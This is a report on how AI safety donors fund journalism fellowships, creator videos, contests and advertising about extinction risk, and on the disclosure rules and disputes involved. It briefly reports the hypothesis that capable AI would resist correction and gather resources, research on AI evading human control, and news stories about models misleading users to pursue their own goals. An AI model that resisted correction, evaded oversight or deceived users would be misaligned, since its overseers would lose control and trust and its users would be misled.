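# How AI safety nonprofits fund public communication about extinction risk, and the dispute over disclosure

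## The money, the forms it takes and the disclosure rules

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Several philanthropies and nonprofits that take this risk seriously now pay to tell the public about it by funding journalism fellowships, sponsored YouTube videos, residencies for online creators, advertising and petitions. Supporters say that the public is badly informed about a grave danger and that the AI industry spends more on its own message. Critics say that the spending creates undue alarm, that audiences often do not know about the funding, and that some of the money comes from people with stakes in AI companies.

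The extinction argument starts with several companies' attempts to build systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. A very capable system with somewhat different goals would tend to resist correction and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal, and people might then lose control for good. Experts dispute almost every step of this argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate how complicated the real world is. Yet when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put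 the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 5%. These views are compatible, since the first concerns imminent danger and the second concerns danger at any time. McQue's guide for the broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

### The funders and their turn to the public

A few technology donors supply much of the money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its staff mostly recommend grants, which the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, or another donor then pays, so one grant can appear under two names.

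Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of recommenders assesses applications in rounds. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

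For about a decade, donors like these concentrated on elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants that urged powerful institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that the people they trained found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. By 2026 part of the AI safety community (the researchers, advocates, nonprofits and donors who work mainly on preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI) had decided that it was short of communicators. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022, later launched Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. He told the newspaper that such research was now plentiful and that the field needed people to explain it to everyone else.

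The case for mass outreach rests partly on polling. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. This finding seems to call for the kind of communication Seismic does. Some respondents may also know the argument about existential risk and find unemployment more pressing, so the low ranking does not prove ignorance. The political argument for outreach is more convincing. Anger at AI companies has spread across both American parties, and the safety groups see an opportunity.

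Creators, meaning people or teams who publish to their own online audience, are an obvious channel. The political strategist Weber (2026) points out in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* that one in five Americans, and 37% of adults under 30, regularly get news from social media influencers. Followers tend to see creators as peers, which is a large part of why funders pay them.

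Some grantmakers credit most of the concrete progress so far, such as export controls on chips and companies' own safety policies, to people who worked for years out of public view. They think public persuasion may be necessary but is a small part of the work.

### How much control the money buys

A payer can support communication in at least six ways. The table orders them roughly by how much influence the payer has over the result.

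| Form | What the payer provides | What the payer can usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| General support | Money that the recipient spends as it sees fit | Whether to give again |
| Project grant | Money for a described piece of work | Which proposals go ahead |
| Paid fellowship | A stipend, often with training or a placement | Who takes part, what they learn, sometimes how much they publish on the topic |
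| Free expert advice | Briefings, fact-checks, introductions | Which experts and evidence the creator meets |
| Sponsorship | A fee for a particular video, segment or post | The message in the paid part, sometimes the script |
| Bought advertising | A fee to a platform or publisher for space | Every word |

The order is only approximate. A small organisation that lives on one donor's annual gift has a strong reason to keep that donor happy, even though general support looks like the loosest arrangement and no contract will record the pressure. A fellowship can dictate what creators cover without dictating their opinions. One eight-week programme for creators in Berkeley, which The Philadelphia Inquirer visited, required 60% of participants' content in that period to deal with AI's effects on society, from workplace automation to catastrophe. Free advice can shape a script more than money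 does, and it leaves no payment for anyone to find. A sponsor's influence depends almost entirely on the contract, which may require a thirty-second mention or give the sponsor approval of the final cut.

Some funders and recipients adopt an editorial firewall, a rule that funders have no say over what the people they fund publish. The rule does not limit the funder's earlier choice of whom to support, so a donor can still shape what gets published by funding only applicants who are already worried about extinction.

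### What the law requires a creator to disclose

American law polices hidden payment mainly in two fields, commerce and elections. Most messages about AI extinction belong to neither.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive commercial advertising. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply the ban to people who praise a product for an advertiser. These endorsers must disclose any tie to the seller that might affect the credibility of their praise and that a significant minority of the audience would not expect. Such ties include cash payments, free goods, family relationships and early access to a product. The disclosure must be difficult to miss, and it must be spoken if the praise is spoken.

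Creators do not have to disclose how much they were paid. In its published answers to advertisers and influencers, the Federal Trade Commission advises that the word "paid" is enough whether the creator received $100 or $1,000. It also warns that a note in a YouTube video's description is not enough on its own, and that a platform's built-in label may not be enough either.

Whether the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure rules cover advocacy depends largely on how they define an endorsement. The definition is a promotional message for a product, and "product" includes a service, brand, company or industry. A warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone promotes none of those. A sponsored segment that also asks viewers to join or donate to the sponsoring nonprofit comes closer, since the nonprofit is arguably a brand, but the wording does not settle it. A paid post praising the AI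 industry fits the definition better than one attacking it.

Other limits support the same conclusion. The Federal Trade Commission states that it has no jurisdiction over political advertisements and that the guides lack the force of law. Among corporations, the statute behind the guides covers only those that operate for their own or their members' profit, which excludes most genuine charities but not a creator's own company. So a creator who takes a nonprofit's money to talk about extinction probably has no duty under FTC rules to disclose the payment. Firms that arrange such deals read the law this way. Currant Social's *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content*, an agency's advice to the creators it hires, tells them that FTC requirements cover only commerce and that disclosure of paid political partnerships is up to them. It adds that no client should press them to stay silent.

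Election law has its own, better-known gap. Federal law requires political advertisements to carry a disclaimer naming whoever paid for them. In December 2023 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) approved a rule that updated this requirement for the internet, and the FEC's *Commission updates regulations to address technological advances* (2024) gives its start date as 1 March 2024. The rule covers messages "placed or promoted for a fee", but only a payment to the website, app or advertising platform counts as promotion. A campaign committee's fundraising video therefore needs a disclaimer if the committee pays a platform to boost it, but not if it pays an influencer to share it with followers. The FEC's reason, given in the rule's full text, *Technological Modernization* (2024), is that the followers have chosen to hear from that person. Commissioners Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard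 voted for the rule but complained in an FEC statement that the agency had "missed a golden opportunity" to deal with paid influencers.

Campaign committees must report their spending, but the reports seldom identify the particular posts it paid for. The Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025), which asks the FEC to close the gap, explains that committees usually pay an agency, which then pays the influencers. The 2024 Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to one such agency, which does not appear to list the influencers it works with. Priorities USA, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), expected to pay $5,000 to $15,000 per post and left disclosure to the creator. In 2025 the magazine *Wired* reported that Chorus, a programme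 aligned with the Democrats, offered influencers $8,000 a month under contracts that forbade them to reveal the arrangement. Weber treats Chorus as a model case of dark money, which is money that groups spend to influence politics or opinion without having to name their donors.

The petition is unlikely to be answered soon. The FEC had two members left in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). By then, vacancies had long left it without a quorum, and Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting *The New York Times*, reports that it had gone 19 months without meeting on possible violations.

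Even if the Campaign Legal Center won, little would change for videos about AI extinction. The disclaimer rule applies to political committees, and to messages that urge a vote for or against a candidate or ask for campaign contributions. A charity that funds a video about superintelligence with no candidate in it does not have to include a disclaimer, whether it pays a creator or buys the ad space itself.

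### YouTube's label and the British code

The rule most likely to bind a sponsored video about AI is therefore a private one, set by YouTube. *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels* requires creators to declare sponsorships and other commercial relationships, which puts a label at the start of the video. YouTube's wording covers more than the FTC's. *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines a sponsorship as financing by a company that generally promotes its "brand, message, or product", and a warning about AI is plainly a message. It is less clear whether a nonprofit is a "company" and whether a grant towards a video amounts to financing it "in part".

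The label YouTube long used lasts ten seconds and tells viewers that the video contains paid promotion, with a link to a general explanation. Whether the video names the payer is up to the creator. Enforcement has also depended on creators declaring their deals, though that is changing. PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose* reports that in September 2026 the platform announced software to detect undeclared deals in new uploads and label them automatically. YouTube has not explained what signals the software will use.

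The same form includes a second declaration that matters more for advocacy. Since October 2025, creators have had to state whether a paid promotion is political under European Union law. The definition includes paid content designed to influence a legislative or regulatory process. YouTube withholds such videos from viewers in the EU, so a sponsored video calling for a European AI law could lose its audience there. A similar video aimed at Congress needs no federal disclaimer.

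The CAP Code, Britain's code for non-broadcast advertising, is broader than the American guides in one respect: it counts ideas and causes as products. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies the code, which requires advertisements to be obviously identifiable as such. A creator's paid post counts as an advertisement if the marketer also controls the content. The code does not cover sponsorship that leaves the creator in control, although consumer law may still require disclosure if the payer is selling something. It also exempts advertising whose main function is to influence voters in elections or referendums. Compliance is patchy even for ordinary products. PPC Land cites ASA research in which about 57% of influencer advertising met the disclosure requirements.

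### What tax filings reveal

An outsider who distrusts a label can turn to tax records. Tax-exempt groups in the United States file an annual return, usually Form 990, which anyone may read. What it reveals about donors depends on the type of group:

- A public charity, one kind of 501(c)(3) organisation (the name comes from the tax code), reports its larger donors to the tax authorities but may remove their names from the public copy.
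- A private foundation such as Good Ventures is also a 501(c)(3), but it must publish both its large donors and its grants.
- A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group may lobby without a fixed limit and do some election work, which a charity may not. Since 2020 it has not had to give even the tax authorities its donors' names.

The returns show where money goes more clearly than where it comes from. A charity or a 501(c)(4) group must name each American organisation to which it gives more than $5,000 in a year, so a researcher can often trace a nonprofit's income by searching the returns of foundations that might have supported it. A donor can avoid being identified this way by giving through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity, because the grant then appears under that charity's name.

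Sponsorships are harder to trace than grants. A fee to a YouTube channel is a purchase, and the nonprofit's tax return lists only the five highest-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000. Disclosure can also come late, because a group that follows the calendar year and takes the usual extension can file its 2025 return as late as November 2026, long after people have watched a video it sponsored.

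### Three complaints and five questions

Critics of paid AI outreach often treat three complaints as one: that the payment was hidden, that the payer controlled the content, and that the payer had a private interest in the result. Any one of them can be true when the other two are not.

When payment is hidden, the audience lacks a fact it could use to discount what it hears. A prominent label largely fixes that problem, but it does less to address a payer's control over the content. Two examples in the Federal Trade Commission's guides, both from commerce, show the difference. In the first, a drug company pays for much of a study that an outside laboratory designs and runs. The company should still disclose its funding when it advertises the findings. In the second, a headphone review site sells higher places in its rankings. Disclosure would be inadequate there because the payments determine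 the rankings.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump accuse the AI safety community of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The accusation would apply equally if every video named its sponsor and every creator wrote freely. The alleged problem is a conflict of interest, a tie that could bias someone's judgement whether or not it does. Such a tie is a good reason to check a claim against independent evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false.

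Readers can separate the complaints in any particular case by asking who paid, how much, who controlled the content, what the audience learned about the payment, and what the payer stood to gain. The amount matters separately because the disclosure rules let creators omit it, and a fee worth a year's income tempts a creator more than one worth a week's.

In an invented case, a charity called the Lantern Fund pays the host of a popular physics channel $60,000 for a twenty-minute video on AI extinction. The host opens by stating, aloud and in large type, that the fund paid $60,000, wrote the script and approved the final cut, and YouTube's label also appears. The fund publishes a full list of its donors, none of whom has money in an AI company or anything else to gain from the video. Four of the five answers therefore raise no concern. But the fund chose every sentence, and it removed an interview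 with a researcher who thinks the danger is remote. People who subscribed for the host's own judgement don't get it in this video, even though the video breaks no disclosure rule in the United States or Britain.

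## Journalism fellowships: the Tarbell Center and the NBC News disclosure

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit in San Francisco, pays reporters to cover artificial intelligence in other organisations' newsrooms. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, founded it in 2022. Most of its money comes from donors who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI. Crosson responds to the charge that this money buys coverage by pointing to an editorial firewall. In late 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, complained about Tarbell's part in an NBC News story, which showed that a firewall does not resolve all the concerns about such funding.

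### How a fellow reaches a newsroom

The Tarbell Center's main programme is a one-year fellowship. Tarbell's staff screen applicants with a work test and an interview before any newsroom interviews them, according to the center's *Fellowship* page. From June, fellows take a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and then meet for a week-long summit. They work as reporters at a host newsroom from September to May, and some stay for a second year.

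Tarbell pays the fellows' salaries, offering the 2027–28 class between $75,000 and $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, an article for the news site Semafor, Tani (2025) reports that people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media (the owner of The Verge) all stressed that fellows answer to the host newsroom's editors and not to Tarbell.

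The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Its hosts have included *Time*, which took four fellows over several years, *The Guardian*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *MIT Technology Review* and the *South China Morning Post*. Semafor also took a fellow, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Tarbell also gives reporting grants, which have ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, and funds residencies for senior writers. One resident, Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*, stayed on to run *Transformer*, a publication about advanced AI for decision-makers in government and industry. Tarbell owns, funds and publishes *Transformer*, which has no outside host.

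### The donors

Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, keeps a database of AI safety grants. Its entry for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism lists 17 grants since 2022, worth almost $26 million.

| Donor | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $593,334 | 2% |
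| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven individuals and couples | 7 | $39,193 | 0.2% |

civictech.guide's directory entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several smaller donors missing from Manifund's list, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and ACX Grants. In September 2026, the Tarbell Center returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

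Coefficient Giving's grants to Tarbell include $816,000 in November 2024 and $2,888,000 in August 2025. If Manifund's total is right, the other three grants come to about $19.4 million. Tarbell therefore depends heavily on one donor, and would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

The donor, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended an early grant of $575,000 for the fellowship when it belonged to a group called Training for Good. It placed the grant in its programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". A foundation that simply wanted more technology reporting would have had no reason to use that category, so the choice suggests that the donor hoped to affect who works on catastrophic risk. It is not evidence of how any fellow went on to write.

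### The NBC News story

NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow in September 2025. The next month it published the fellow's article about OpenAI's treatment of its critics, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it (a subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony). The subpoenas all arose from its court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called them overly broad and saw them as intimidation. The Future of Life Institute was one of the critics in the story.

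Tani's 7 December report in Semafor says in one place that the article appeared "last month" and in another that it appeared in October. October is correct. The San Francisco Foundation, which had itself received a subpoena, reposted the article under the date 15 October 2025.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC News. Tani reports that the company was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. Its representatives pointed out that Tarbell had paid the author and that the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, had helped fund Tarbell. NBC News then added a note about the connection without drawing attention to the change.

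The dispute became public in two articles. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused a network of donors of paying to insert reporters into major newsrooms, and cited the NBC note as one example. It came out around the time Semafor was making its own inquiries. Semafor's article followed on 7 December and revealed OpenAI's complaint. OpenAI declined to comment for the Semafor article.

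OpenAI had a good case on disclosure. The article described the Future of Life Institute as a target of OpenAI's tactics, and the institute had helped fund the organisation that paid the author. Many readers would want to know that when deciding how far to trust the article. No advertising or election rule required NBC News to tell them, since a news article is neither an endorsement nor a campaign message, but newsrooms usually hold themselves to a higher standard than the law does. NBC News added a disclosure note after OpenAI complained, so earlier readers did not see it.

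The complaint is much weaker as evidence that the institute influenced the story. The institute's $150,000 went to Tarbell as a whole and made up less than 4% of the grants Tarbell had received by then. The subpoenas were real, and a reporter with no connection to the institute could have found the same seven nonprofits.

Crosson told Semafor that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its factual findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy when it should have examined its own conduct. Both remarks are fair replies to an attack on the article's accuracy, but neither explains why the disclosure was missing.

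### What a firewall can stop

In *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Crosson describes two firewalls. One keeps donors out of Tarbell's work, and the other keeps Tarbell out of the work of the newsrooms it pays. Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of *Time*, said that her organisation was not involved in coverage decisions and had every reason to believe that the newsrooms kept to proper editorial standards.

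These rules forbid donors from ordering, softening or stopping a story. Neither OpenAI nor the Washington Examiner has given an example of a donor doing so at Tarbell. The host newsrooms also have little reason to tolerate such interference, because their names are on the articles.

Critics have a better argument when they object to donors' influence over which people and subjects get funded. A donor can pay for reporting on one subject and not another. Even if every resulting article is accurate and independently edited, the public will read more about the donor's subject than it otherwise would have.

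In its 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center said it hoped every major newsroom would eventually have a team with a deep understanding of large-scale risks from AI. It warned that newsrooms would probably fail to cover AI "with the urgency required", partly because journalists doubted that AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it on a large scale. It attributed these doubts mainly to a lack of engagement with the evidence. *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, Tarbell's appeal for the reporting grants, favours work on current and future harms from the most advanced models, the inner workings of leading AI companies, and lobbying over AI policy. A reporter could apply to investigate whether the danger of extinction is exaggerated, but that isn't among the suggested subjects.

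Tarbell's choice of fellows is harder to judge. Tarbell states that it assesses applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Even if the staff apply this standard in good faith, an interviewer who believes that journalists doubt the danger because they haven't studied it could easily mistake an applicant's doubt for ignorance. Newsrooms then choose from the applicants Tarbell has selected. The summer course might have a similar effect, since Tarbell decides which lecturers the fellows hear.

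Comparing Tarbell with a rival programme helps show how a funder's choice of subjects can influence readers. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists who will each get up to $25,000 to investigate data centres and other AI infrastructure, the models that governments use to make decisions, and surveillance. The Pulitzer Center criticises technology companies for capturing the media with grants and promoting "extinction narratives". People who read only its fellows' work would probably see AI's main dangers differently from people who read only the work of Tarbell's fellows, even if neither organisation ever looked at a draft.

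This argument has limits. Every newsroom chooses subjects for reasons other than their importance, such as what advertisers like and what readers click on. Host editors interview the candidates, can reject their ideas and can end the arrangement, as Semafor did. Much of what Tarbell wants covered, such as corporate lobbying, is a standard subject for investigative reporters.

The influence grows when newsrooms are short of money. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow arrived. The Washington Examiner pointed out that an outside organisation was paying the fellow's salary, which made the job cheap to keep. Even an editor who would never accept instructions from a donor may cover AI more fully than, say, housing, because someone else pays for the AI reporter.

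### The evidence in the fellows' work

The Washington Examiner looked at articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It listed stories about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals, deepfakes, cheating, bias, data security and the energy that data centres use. It gave no totals and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Most of these topics are common in AI reporting, and several, such as energy use and bias, have little to do with the extinction scenarios that worry Tarbell's main donors.

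The same review also mentions favourable coverage of AI. In October 2025 the fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese technology company had used AI to make its research more efficient. Days later the fellow covered a study on how flattering chatbots may harm mental health. The Washington Examiner treated the second article as a sign that even reporters who write favourable stories often write negative ones, but covering both a benefit and a harm in one week is ordinary journalism.

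Tani reports that the fellows have produced scoops, some favourable to AI and others critical of OpenAI or Anthropic. The stories critical of Anthropic are evidence against the suspicion that the fellowship serves Anthropic's investors, who include Moskovitz. They are weak evidence against ideological bias, because many people who fear an AI catastrophe also criticise Anthropic. The stories favourable to AI are better evidence against that bias. Critical reporting on Coefficient Giving would be a stronger test of the firewall than either kind of story, but neither Tarbell nor its hosts gave an example when they defended the programme.

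Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety group Apollo Research and has been interviewed by Tarbell fellows, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell through Manifund in September 2025. He wrote that the fellows were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but had read the research, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than he was used to, though he did not mean that they shared his opinions. His specific praise is some of the best evidence about the quality of the fellows' work, but it also involves a small version of the NBC problem, because a source was steering money to the organisation that trained the reporters who quoted him. Tarbell returned that donation with the others from Manifund.

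This evidence makes crude interference unlikely, but it does not measure how the funding affects the subjects fellows cover. A proper test would compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat whose salaries the newsroom paid.

Even a favourable result would not settle whether newsrooms should accept the money. Tani thinks editors should be wary of reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view on such a big story, when trust in the media is at a record low. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, generally opposes vetting donors for their politics. He argues in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that a newsroom with a list of banned donors invites doubts about whether it can cover those donors fairly, and seems to endorse all the others. His approach makes disclosure more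 important, because readers have to take donors' politics into account themselves if the newsroom doesn't.

### AI companies' own grants to newsrooms

OpenAI has also distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms in the last few years, by Tofel's count, in addition to several large one-off gifts. He calls this a large multiple of what Microsoft or Google has given. Anthropic had not started funding newsrooms when he wrote in October 2026. Tofel has done occasional consulting for two organisations that pass on OpenAI's money, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism.

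OpenAI's cash grants are close to the $26 million Tarbell has raised since 2022. The sums are not strictly comparable, because Tarbell spends part of its money on training, its own staff and *Transformer*. But the usual claim that the industry vastly outspends the AI safety community does not obviously hold for journalism grants.

Lenfest's programme pays newsrooms to experiment with AI in their own work, whereas Tarbell pays for reporting about AI and the companies that make it. In the first round of Lenfest's programme, in 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft each promised $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in September 2026, this time without Microsoft. Credits are worth something only to newsrooms that use the company's products.

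That makes OpenAI's grants more of a threat to a newsroom's general attitude than to any particular article. Tofel assumes the company sees the grants as marketing, which may encourage people to adopt its products and weaken calls to regulate or tax it. He trusts editors to keep their independence but thinks larger grants increase the temptation to go easy on the donor.

People who have taken fellowship money report no pressure. Ben Werdmuller, a former senior director of technology at ProPublica, hired two AI fellows through the Lenfest programme. He writes in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (Werdmuller, 2026) that he never felt he had to give up the extreme caution that suits such a newsroom. Newsrooms that host Tarbell fellows say much the same. Believing one group and dismissing the other would be inconsistent, and both benefited from the arrangement they were defending.

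Tofel is less worried about the wave of donations he expects from people who got rich from AI, partly because there will be many donors with different motives. Tarbell doesn't yet have that protection, because 89% of its grant money comes from a single philanthropy.

### Disclosure since the dispute

Tofel also argues that when an AI company ultimately pays for a newsroom's AI product, the newsroom should name both the company and any intermediary that handled the money. He was writing about tools, but the rule suits reporting at least as well. Few readers know who funds the Tarbell Center, so they learn very little from a disclosure that names only Tarbell. NBC's added note was useful because it also named the Future of Life Institute.

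Under its current policy, Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose the support they receive. A newsroom can presumably decline this request, and it could comply by naming Tarbell but not its donors. There is no sign that NBC News or another host newsroom adopted a new general disclosure rule during 2026.

In 2025, Tarbell planned a $500,000 trial of direct grants to newsrooms. In October 2026, it pledged to spend $10 million on them by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). It expects most of these grants to be between $50,000 and $500,000. The first, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make for NPR. NPR received another $250,000 for a desk that covers how AI intersects with politics, money and power, a subject that includes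 Tarbell's own funders.

The firewall is harder to maintain with an institutional grant than with a fellowship, because a newsroom that builds a desk or programme around a grant may have to close it when the money stops. Losing a fellow means losing one reporter whom the newsroom never paid.

Newton also had an earlier connection with Tarbell. Creative Writing News lists Newton on the panel of journalists that assessed applications for Tarbell's reporting grants. It describes the panel as independent, although Hashim, who edits Tarbell's publication, was also a member. Nothing suggests that Newton had a say in the new fund. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with Newton's newsletter, *Platformer*.

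*Transformer* discloses its funding more directly than most hosts do. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* page names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and states that funders have no role in editorial decisions. The publication also takes positions. On 9 November 2026 its editor called for Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to resign. Huang resigned three days later, and the board reappointed him on 23 November.

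Later that month critics turned to Jasmine Sun, whom *The New York Times* had just hired to write about AI for its opinion section. On 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price for its stock market debut, the newspaper published her essay on what Anthropic's employees believe. Sun had earlier received money from Tarbell and from Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic, and the essay mentioned neither. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed the accusation from the American website ZeroHedge in *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), and noted that there was no direct evidence that investors had interfered with the essay.

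Crosson replied that Tarbell had not funded the essay. In August it had funded a story by Sun about data centres, and that story disclosed the grant. His answer is correct, and the newsroom followed Tarbell's disclosure policy. But the policy covers only the article that the grant paid for, and readers may still want to know about the grant when they read the writer's later work. The essay appeared three months after the grant, and the newspaper could easily have added a sentence disclosing it.

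## Grants and advertising: the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute gave the Tarbell Center $150,000, a small sum compared with what it spends on its own public communication. The institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, according to its *Finances* page. It funds creators, runs contests and helps make videos, and it has bought television advertising since February 2026.

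### The Digital Media Accelerator

The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator, launched in 2025, pays for videos, podcasts, newsletters and social media posts about the risks of AI. The institute looks for creators who already have a following or a strong idea for reaching people new to the subject. The examples on its *Digital Media Accelerator* page include a series of YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter on safety research, and a short series about jobs on an existing education channel. The institute is especially interested in creators who will cover AI safety regularly.

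Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told *The Washington Post* that the accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026 (*The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the report). The application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. The programme's page does not name the recipients or give the size of any grant. Some recipients may well credit the institute in their videos, but without a list, outsiders cannot tell how many do.

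One recipient, Petr Lebedev, has published his figures. He has a doctorate in physics, used to work for the large science channel Veritasium, and now runs the YouTube channel SciencePetr, which had about 40,000 subscribers when he appealed for money on Manifund. He reported receiving $35,000 from the institute and $120,000 from BlueDot for three videos promoting its courses. At $35,000 each, the accelerator's 30 projects would have cost about $1 million, though a single grant is a poor basis for an estimate.

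Lebedev's subjects include AI benchmarks and what happens when people let machines do their thinking. This fits the *Post*'s observation that videos funded by AI safety groups don't always discuss the most dire forecasts, and that some simply explain how fast the technology is improving. But he also wants his videos to "get people to vote, to march, to change careers".

In its public call, the institute neither asks to approve scripts nor promises to leave them alone, but it makes its own view clear. The first sentence describes AI companies as "recklessly racing" to build systems they have no way to control. In September 2026 the institute gave priority to three subjects: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to turn away from it, the harms and incidents that advanced systems cause, and the ways people might lose control of them. A creator who thinks the companies can control their systems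 could still apply, but would be asking the institute to fund work that contradicts its stated view.

Successful applicants must now disclose the institute's support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This is probably more than American law requires, but the wording is vague. A creator could mention the grant aloud at the start of a video, or put it at the bottom of the description where few people look, and defend either as appropriate.

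The requirement is also fairly new. Neither an earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* page nor the copy of the call on Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Digital Media Accelerator* listing includes it. The institute may have written disclosure into its grant agreements from the start, but early applicants could not have learned that from the call.

### Contests, stories and videos

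The institute kept more control over its Keep the Future Human Creative Contest, which offered more than $100,000 in cash prizes for digital media about existential risk from AI. The contest is named after an essay by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute. In it, he argues that humanity should "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

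Entrants had until 30 November 2025 to submit writing, videos, games or workshops. Aguirre and his colleagues judged the entries, which had to show an understanding of the essay's main ideas. The institute also offered a $30 Amazon voucher to anyone who referred an entrant, if the entrant completed a sincere submission.

The contest asked for work that would inspire action on AI safety, and the essay's author was one of the judges, so a critic had little reason to enter, even though none of these rules required agreement with the essay. Contests are a cheap way to spread a message, because every entrant does the work and only the winners get paid. The institute had tried the format in 2024 with Superintelligence Imagined, which offered five prizes of $10,000 for creative work about the risks of superintelligence.

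The Future of Life Institute made a more conventional grant to the AI Narrative Project. The institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) entry lists the amount, $250,000, and the person in charge, Romain Vakilitabar. The money is meant to "democratize AI discourse" and to encourage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media, with help from PopShift, Metagov and RadicalXChange. The entry is much more detailed than what the institute publishes about its accelerator grants. A researcher can look it up, but people who come across one of the stories will learn about the grant only if the storyteller mentions it.

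The institute's role in some videos is less clear. In a summer 2024 newsletter titled *New $4 million grants program!*, the Future of Life Institute announced that it had "helped to produce" a video about AI risk with the YouTube channel Pindex and the actor Stephen Fry, but it did not say whether it had contributed money, research or part of the script.

The Future of Life Institute's *Communications* page features five more recent videos, with titles such as *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*. The institute says it made them itself or with other creators, but does not say which are which or name the creators. It does say that it produced two short films on autonomous weapons itself, which together have had more than 75 million views.

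### Protect What's Human

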